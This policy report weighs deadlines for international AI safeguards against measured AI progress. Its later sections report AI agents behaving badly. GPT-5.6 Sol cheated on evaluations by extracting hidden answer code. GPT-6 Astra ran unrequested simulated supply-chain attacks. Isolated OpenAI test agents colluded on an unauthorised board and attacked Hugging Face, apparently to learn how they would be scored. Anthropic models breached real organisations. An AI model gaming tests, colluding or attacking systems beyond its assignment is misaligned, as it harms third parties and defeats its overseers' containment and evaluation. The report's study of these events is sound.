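# Whether a deadline for international AI safeguards can be justified

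## The calls for dated AI safeguards and what they ask

International AI safeguards are rules, tests, limits and oversight bodies that countries share to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Governments have so far built them piecemeal, and since 2025 scientists, campaigners and the head of the United Nations have asked for common ones by a stated date. The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025 set a deadline of the end of 2026. The latest request came on 23 November 2026 at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, as quoted by Arab News.

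A deadline here is a calendar date by which someone asks or requires a specific party to have done a specific thing. Whether a deadline is justified depends heavily on what governments should have done by then, which is harder to state than either date.

### The Bridgetown appeal

Guterres hosted the summit with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. Three days beforehand, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that about 150 participants were expected, including ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, industry leaders, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome.

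Guterres had raised the idea of a framework two months earlier. In mid-September he told reporters that there was no time to prepare an AI summit for the General Assembly, although one would make sense "at the right moment", according to the Associated Press report in Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Opening the Assembly's General Debate the following week, he called for work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework backed by independent oversight. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports no date for the framework in its account of the speech, but the reports from Bridgetown give the year.

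At the press conference that closed the summit, Guterres described a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country put all this into practice. The list comes from the UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Officials could write down most of these measures, but independent oversight needs an institution with staff, money and access to the models. Guterres asked for a framework "backed by" such oversight, which leaves open whether the overseer should exist within the year or the document need only provide for one.

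Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies and one of the summit's organisers, was blunter about the legal form. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said on 20 November, describing something that countries could use to build their own national safety systems. A treaty creates binding obligations under international law, which a declaration or a voluntary framework does not. In an interview before the summit with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, Gill said that countries would make different choices but could share some features, such as common terminology, comparable evaluations of AI models and reports on serious incidents and near misses. Where risks remained, a country might turn to insurance or prepare for some of them to materialise. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres,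 in his address, also wanted stronger national approaches without a one-size-fits-all model.

A non-binding framework has some advantages. It needs no ratification by parliaments, so states can use it as soon as they agree on it, and a government that rejects foreign rules on its companies may still accept a common vocabulary for testing AI. It also suits Gill's broad view of the risks. Much of the debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few laboratories in the United States and China build. Gill told Goldberg that the risks "do not arise only at the frontier" and can appear wherever someone deploys AI without adequate safeguards or knowledge of local conditions. Citing the World Bank's World Development Report, he said that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

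That gap is a reason to act however fast frontier models improve, because a country without an incident response team needs one either way. Evidence about the pace of AI therefore supports only part of what Guterres requested, mainly the testing and oversight of advanced models. The drawback of a non-binding framework is that a state can join it and then ignore it without breaking any obligation.

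At the closing press conference Guterres also described the request differently, saying that the UN and Barbados were calling for member states to "begin discussions" on the framework. He may well have said both things to the same reporters, since Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states at the close of the summit to develop it within a year. The two requests are compatible if talks start at once and finish by November 2027, but they set very different tests of whether governments have complied. A single meeting is enough to begin discussions, and the UN has already scheduled one, the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027. Developing a framework requires a document that states accept. If no such document exists in November 2027, a government that sent a delegation to New York can still claim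 to have done what the UN asked.

The summit also produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua attributes the one-year date to Guterres. It reports that the Call itself appeals to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley added that participants wanted shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which AI models run, and support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding. The hosts hope for initial pledges of about three billion US dollars to a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building but name no donors. It is not yet known which states will formally join, and the newspaper found no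 evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, almost eleven months before his deadline, so his successor will decide whether to hold anyone to it. Gill called Bridgetown a starting point and named three occasions in 2027 for putting its ideas into practice: the New York dialogue in May, a Swiss summit on AI in June, and the G20 summit of large economies in Manchester in December, which falls after Guterres's deadline.

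News reports made the request sound firmer than it was. Arab News quoted Guterres's verb, "develop", but its opening line said "adopt". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* said he asked states to "establish, by next year" a framework. The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) left out the framework, although the summary beneath it kept both the framework and the word "develop". Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reported a call for a global system for regulating AI, which is close to the opposite of Gill's description. Readers of the Euronews headline would expect working protections by November 2027, rather than the text that Guterres's quoted words suggest.

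### Four things a date can attach to

The confusion is easier to sort out with the stages of international rule-making in view. A date can attach to any of them:

- Opening talks. Governments start a negotiation with a stated purpose. This costs them little, because attending commits nobody to a result.
- Agreeing a text. Negotiators settle the wording and governments adopt it. Much depends here on how the body takes decisions: under a consensus rule, any one state can block the outcome.
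- Entry into force. A binding agreement starts to create obligations for the states that have ratified it, usually once a set number have done so. A declaration never reaches this stage, and the nearest equivalent is a government writing its contents into national law.
- Working safeguards. Evaluators are running the tests, the oversight body has staff and access, and somebody has the power to act when a model fails.

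Only working safeguards protect anyone directly. The earlier stages matter because they lead there, and each one takes time. Suppose that states agree a text at time *T*, that a further period *R* passes before it enters into force, and that the safeguard has a lead time *L*, meaning the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it in operation. Protection then begins at about

*T* + *R* + *L*.

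For a voluntary framework, *R* is zero. If states agreed one in November 2027 and then needed, for illustration, eighteen months to set up the testing it describes, protection would start in May 2029. The sum overstates the delay if work on the safeguard begins before the text is ready, and national institutes can start developing tests that early. Even so, a deadline for agreeing a text always implies a later date for protection.

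Guterres's statement about the next year concerns agreeing a text, and a separate statement concerns beginning discussions. Neither statement sets a date for entry into force, which does not apply to a non-binding framework, or for working safeguards, which he left to each country.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign, asked for much more. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September, as heads of government gathered for that year's UN General Assembly. Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (a non-profit that works on AI governance) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. By the launch, more than 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people had signed, including ten Nobel laureates, former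 heads of state, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A few senior employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals, but neither their companies nor the governments that the campaign addressed had signed.

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. The Call leaves governments to draw up the list, but the campaign's accompanying material gives examples, such as handing AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons (a use) and a system copying itself without human permission (a behaviour). The signatories want the lines to be "clear and verifiable". Verification means that one party to an agreement can check that another is keeping it. A government can renounce a use by giving an order to its own officials, but ruling out a behaviour requires testing models for it, in other countries as well, and being able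 to tell a pass from a failure.

The demand is for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". On a plain reading, the deadline applies to all of this, so the safeguards would have to be working, and every earlier stage complete, within fifteen months of the launch. The deadline could also apply to the agreement alone, with the words about enforcement describing what the agreement should provide for. Much of the press instead reported a call for a "political agreement" by the end of 2026. Governments could meet that with a declaration, which would not be legally binding.

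The ambitious wording is defensible as advocacy. If campaigners ask only for a statement, governments may issue one and treat the matter as closed, but a statement would not satisfy a demand for enforcement. The ambition also makes the Call less credible. A critic can dismiss all of it by arguing that nobody negotiates, ratifies and builds an inspection system in fifteen months, without discussing whether the red lines are right.

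As December 2026 begins, governments have met neither version of the demand. Five weeks before the deadline, the head of the UN was still asking them to start discussing a framework that would prohibit nothing outright, at a summit where no negotiations were planned. The later occasions that Gill listed are all in 2027. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, are the clearest case of a proposed red line already under negotiation, and the target date for those talks has slipped too. *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (Mishra, 2025) reported that Guterres wanted a legally binding ban by 2026, but states have now extended the talks to 2028.

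The missed deadline is evidence against the date the campaigners chose. It is weaker evidence against deadlines in general, because no government had agreed to this one. The campaign was asking governments both to commit to the deadline and to meet it.

### Two calls without a date

Governments themselves have signed two other appeals, and neither sets a date. Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models during the General Assembly in September 2026. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said after the Bridgetown summit that it had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

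The Paris Call for AI Security came out of a summit that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted, and its signatories include AI companies. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November. Three days later, in a video message to Bridgetown, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. One more state and one more developer may have joined in between, or the two men may have counted differently.

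About 160 of the UN's 193 members have not signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, and about 175 have not signed the French one. The number of signatories is a poor guide to a call's influence, however, because few countries build frontier models. Berliner Zeitung cites an article by Gill and the security scholar Renata Dwan, who point out that the United States and China did not support earlier central initiatives on AI safety. A call without the support of the governments that have authority over the leading laboratories has to influence those laboratories in another way.

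Macron argued that agreement to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets. If large importing economies adopted that rule, a developer in a country that had not signed would lose sales by refusing to comply. Mottley wanted something similar on a smaller scale. In answers reported by allAfrica, she agreed that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that Barbados needs an emergency "kill switch" for the models it buys. She said the ability to switch them off has to be "a condition of the sale". Both ideas attach a consequence to a company's conduct, and neither needs a calendar date.

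| Call | Date | What the date attaches to | Who is to act | If the date passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's appeal at Bridgetown, November 2026 | November 2027 | An agreed text; at the closing press conference, also the opening of talks | All UN member states, none of them bound | No stated consequence |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | End of 2026 | Working safeguards on the plain reading; an agreed text in much of the press | All governments, none of them bound | No stated consequence |
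| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | None | Nothing | The states that signed, by political commitment only | Does not arise |
| Paris Call for AI Security, 2026 | None | Nothing | The states and developers that signed, by political commitment only | Does not arise; Macron would tie market access to its principles |

A deadline, as defined in this report, can be binding or merely requested. Both dates in the table are requests. No one is obliged to do anything by either date, and no institution has the task of announcing that governments have missed it, so any pressure on governments has to come from publicity and from other governments.

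Those who draft such appeals have a reason to leave out the date, because governments can then sign without risking a visible failure. This probably helps to explain why 32 states signed one call within two months. The drawback is that there is never a day when anyone can say the signatories have failed. An undated agreement can partly make up for this by tying duties to events. Its parties might define a capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability at which stricter duties are meant to apply. They might also adopt a capability trigger, which is a rule that takes effect when a model reaches that threshold. The rule could, for example, require governments to meet.

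### The argument for a date

None of the four appeals sets out a full argument for putting safeguards on a calendar. The case that would support one has four premises:

1. AI systems with dangerous capabilities may arrive soon.
2. Safeguards that come late cost more than safeguards that come early and are imperfect.
3. A stated date makes it more likely that governments act in time.
4. Useful safeguards can be ready by that date.

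The premise about arrival depends partly on measurement, and two terms recur in the evidence. The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The doubling time of a measured quantity is the time it takes to double if its trend holds. At Bridgetown, Guterres cited a different kind of evidence, the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found, as Radio Generation quotes him, that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities". A calendar date needs some estimate of when the gap between protection and ability becomes dangerous, which such a finding does not provide.

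"May" is the right word in the premise. A supporter of a deadline has to show only that the chance of dangerous capability arriving early is large enough to justify acting, not that it will arrive by a particular month. How large the chance must be depends on the harm that acting late or early would do. If a late start would do great or irreversible harm, a modest chance of early arrival is enough. If early rules would do serious harm, by fixing the wrong tests in place or slowing useful applications, the chance has to be higher. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president Brad Smith raised both concerns. He said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread needed to speed up, above all in the Global South.

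Someone can believe that danger is near and delay is harmful and still not want a deadline. Those beliefs are reasons to act quickly, but they do not show that setting a date helps. A critic may think that governments that expect to miss one deadline will learn to ignore the next. The case for a deadline, unlike the case for urgency, therefore also depends on whether a date changes how governments behave, which no measurement of AI models can settle.

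Readiness then limits which date makes sense. Write *C* for the time at which dangerous capability arrives. Safeguards are in time if

*T* + *R* + *L* ≤ *C*,

so the latest useful date for an agreed text is *C* − *R* − *L*. Suppose, purely to see how the sum works, that the capability arrives in January 2029, that ratification takes a year and that the lead time is eighteen months. States would have needed a treaty text by July 2026. With a voluntary framework and no ratification the date moves to July 2027, four months before the one that Guterres set. The soft form that Gill described thus buys time, though it leaves states free to ignore what they have agreed. Since *C* is uncertain, there is no single correct answer to the sum, only dates that run more or less risk of being too late.

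The premises also have to concern the same date and the same safeguards. Otherwise, someone could defend the first with evidence about frontier models, the second with the harm a catastrophe would cause, and the fourth with the ease of agreeing on common terminology, and end up with a deadline for something that would not have prevented the catastrophe. The Red Lines campaigners ask for prohibitions with enforcement, which would do much against the dangers they describe but are hard to have ready in time. Guterres's framework is easier to have ready, but how much it would prevent depends on the independent oversight he asks for, and he left the timing of that oversight vague.

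## Whether measured AI progress supports a particular date

Showing that AI systems with dangerous capabilities may arrive soon doesn't require a known arrival date, but it does require more than evidence of fast progress, because fast progress towards a distant danger can still leave plenty of time. People who infer a date from the speed of progress usually rely on a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

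### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart plots the time horizon of leading models against their release dates. To produce the chart, METR needs tasks with known human completion times. Its current suite has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a computer can score the attempts.

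Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the pattern. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a human time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*),

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. For a chance of 80%, the term (*t* / *H*)^*b* has to equal one quarter, so if *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic built in early 2026, fits that ratio. Its 50% reading was roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% reading as 4 hours.

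A time horizon of 16 hours describes how hard a task is. It does not mean the model can work alone for 16 hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because its testers start with no knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, so these January estimates are slightly out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, at about 12 hours.

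The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the trend starts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said the pace might have increased in 2024. In January 2026, METR recalculated the doubling time as 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. People now commonly cite a doubling time of about four months. The shorter trends describe the current generation of models, but they rest on fewer data points and a shorter history than the long trend.

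METR warns on the chart that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. Only 31 tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. Once a model completes many of the hardest tasks, a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, and he quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

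Cheating also makes newer models harder to measure. When METR ran the suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured result therefore depended heavily on how METR (2026) detected and treated such attempts.

METR published a wider set of tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still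 growing exponentially. Progress on tasks that a computer can check has been fast, and these results show no sign that it has stopped.

### From a doubling time to a date

If a horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *D* months, it reaches *H*₁ after

*D* × log₂(*H*₁ / *H*₀) months.

Take a working month of 167 hours as the target and the Mythos Preview reading of 16 hours as the start. The ratio is about 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. METR added that reading to its chart on 8 May 2026, and counting from then gives these dates:

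| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | about 10 months | March 2027 |
| About four months | about 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | about 22 months | March 2028 |

The choice of trend alone moves the date by a year. Guterres asked for a framework by November 2027, which is later than two of these dates and earlier than the third.

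Uncertainty about the starting point matters as much. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or almost 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The required success rate also matters. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 4 hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month. On the four-month trend, a model would reach a working month at that success rate in about February 2028 instead of June 2027. Requiring 80% success on the faster trend therefore gives nearly the same date as using the slowest trend.

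Critics have also questioned METR's estimates of how long its tasks take humans. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR drew these times from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. He also argues that the tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, since they seldom involve other people or scarce resources, for instance. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and an error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that moves a date by about five months. The effect of giving harder tasks to stronger testers remains untested.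 If METR did this, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, so the 89-day trend probably overstates the pace of progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, are both above that range. The rise from 60 to 320 minutes between them implies a doubling about every 113 days, which is closer to four months than to 89 days, although two models are too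 few to establish a trend.

The target is the least certain part of the calculation. A working month is a convenient round length, and METR does not claim that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person that long. A better suite of tasks would narrow the range of dates in the table, but governments still would not know which task length to worry about.

### Other measures of pace

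Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The combined score hides some unevenness across fields, and on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164.

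Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts the rise at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both figures appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, Epoch's rate implies a doubling every 4.3 months and OpenAI's every 3.7 months. These rates agree with METR's recent trend, but the rule comes from models that METR had measured, so the index offers only partly independent support. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for tasks longer than METR can measure well.

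The most striking recent estimate comes from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and published their findings on 5 November. They found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models, on the company's own version of the index, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more sources of error, was that progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR credited about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.)

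If this continues, extrapolating at a constant rate will give dates that are too late. With the full 1.9-fold acceleration applied to the four-month trend, going from 16 hours to a working month would take about seven months instead of 13.5, ending in December 2026. This estimate probably counts some of the acceleration twice, because the recent models behind the four-month figure already benefited from it. It also applies a finding about one company to the whole industry.

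The finding itself warrants caution. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. The faster trend also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, although he doubts that reading. In an analysis that Naam cites, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI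 contributed.

A small experiment avoids some of these problems by holding the task constant. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, which had an unusually clear measure of success. Still, it compares two models released in the same year, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to better researchers choosing the better model.

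The Anthropic episode also offers a rare test of whether anyone can date a threshold. Anthropic had drawn a line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and promised stronger security and monitoring by then. In its August risk report, the company said that it did not believe its models had reached the line. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the November assessment, read the results as showing that they had, as Mowshowitz quotes her. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

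Although the company had defined the threshold in advance and METR had 11 weeks of access to internal data, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2. If experts cannot agree whether a company has already passed a defined threshold, a forecast of the month when the industry will pass a vaguer one deserves little confidence.

### Performance on real work

Naam objects that the tasks behind the METR chart are much tidier than the work people actually do. He compared the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI agents working inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, agents managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's horizon with the Epoch index were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times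 as long as the OpenAI one. Naam also finds that the length of real tasks agents could manage at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

A gap of that size pushes dates back a long way, even if agents improve as fast on real work as on the benchmark. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, agents at OpenAI would reach a working month around November 2029, or later if the gap is widening, as Naam argues.

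OpenAI's own estimates suggest much faster progress than Naam's 80% figures do, though at lower success rates. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the company estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at these success rates more than doubled in seven months. However, OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

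An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of at most a few hours on OpenAI's work, much shorter than the 16 hours on METR's suite for a model tested months earlier. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. This variation in success rates probably explains why the 80% horizon is so short. If agents often fail at some kinds of work even when the task is brief, making the tasks shorter does little to raise the average to 80%.

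Other tests of real work support Naam's view of the level of AI capability. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tried on tasks from its own staff met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that top its index. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved on the existing record by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 per percentage point. Both models have since had successors.

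Models are further behind on work that calls for judgement. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in work that calls for judgement to remain difficult to establish.

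Businesses have been slow to rely on AI too. On the same Census question, the share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Faster, Please! argues that a record on METR's chart will not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Slow adoption is a good argument against forecasts of sudden economic upheaval, but it matters less for a safeguards deadline, because a model can do serious damage from inside the laboratory that built it, before any business buys it.

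The choice among these measures should depend on the danger the deadline is meant to prevent. Recursive self-improvement would require AI to choose research directions well, so results on judgement and messy work matter a great deal. Hacking resembles the tasks in METR's suite much more closely, because an intruder learns at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again. An attacker can also tolerate a success rate that no employer would accept. The real-work figures therefore support a later date for automated research than for dangerous cyberattacks.

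### Hacking and the incidents of 2026

The evidence on hacking is more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and its own results on cyber tasks were above the earlier trend. In September it published tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other systems rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, but nobody had asked for them and their targets were outside the assignment, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These rates reflect both what a model can do and what it tends to do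 unprompted, so they don't show how fast either is growing.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety rules. By OpenAI's own definition, then, one dangerous capability already exists. Any international framework adopted from now on will come after it, and governments still have to decide how long to leave it without common safeguards.

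AI agents have also attacked real systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

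Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents are strong evidence that present controls are inadequate. Two leading laboratories failed to contain their agents, and both learned what had happened after the damage was done. The incidents support the UN scientific panel's finding, which Guterres cited at Bridgetown, that guardrails are lagging behind capabilities. A government can conclude without a forecast that tests on powerful agents require better isolation and faster reporting.

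The incidents are weak evidence about dates. The Hugging Face attack arose from a hacking test in which OpenAI had given agents a reason to look for weaknesses, and faulty configuration contributed to Anthropic's cases. Nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without trouble, so it is impossible to calculate a rate of incidents or a trend. More incidents in 2027 could mean that agents had become more capable, that companies were running more tests, or that they had started looking at their logs, while fewer might only mean that companies had fixed their configurations. Company pauses after such incidents bear on what triggers action, which is a separate question.

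### What forecasters conclude

METR's report on Anthropic persuaded several prominent forecasters to bring their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all, Mother Jones reports. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls the view that an overthrow could come by May an outlier. It adds that even most people who worry about such extreme risks think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

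Mowshowitz shares much of their alarm but does not reach their conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below one half. He warns equally against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the crucial events happen later. Deadlines should avoid both problems, and a framework would have the second if governments regarded it as pointless once 2027 passed without those events.

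The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Both dates are at least twenty years later than Kokotajlo's.

Part of the disagreement is about what to forecast. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much harder standard to meet than being able to carry out a serious cyberattack. It also ran its survey in April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic, and has since suggested, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the forecasters who revised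 their views in November were largely reacting to the same redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

Despite the spread, the premise about arrival still has support, because it requires only a real chance that dangerous capabilities arrive soon. The evidence on hacking is stronger than the premise requires. The measured acceleration at Anthropic makes it hard to dismiss the chance that AI will take over its own development within the next few years, but the results on real work make it unreasonable to treat 2027 as the expected date.

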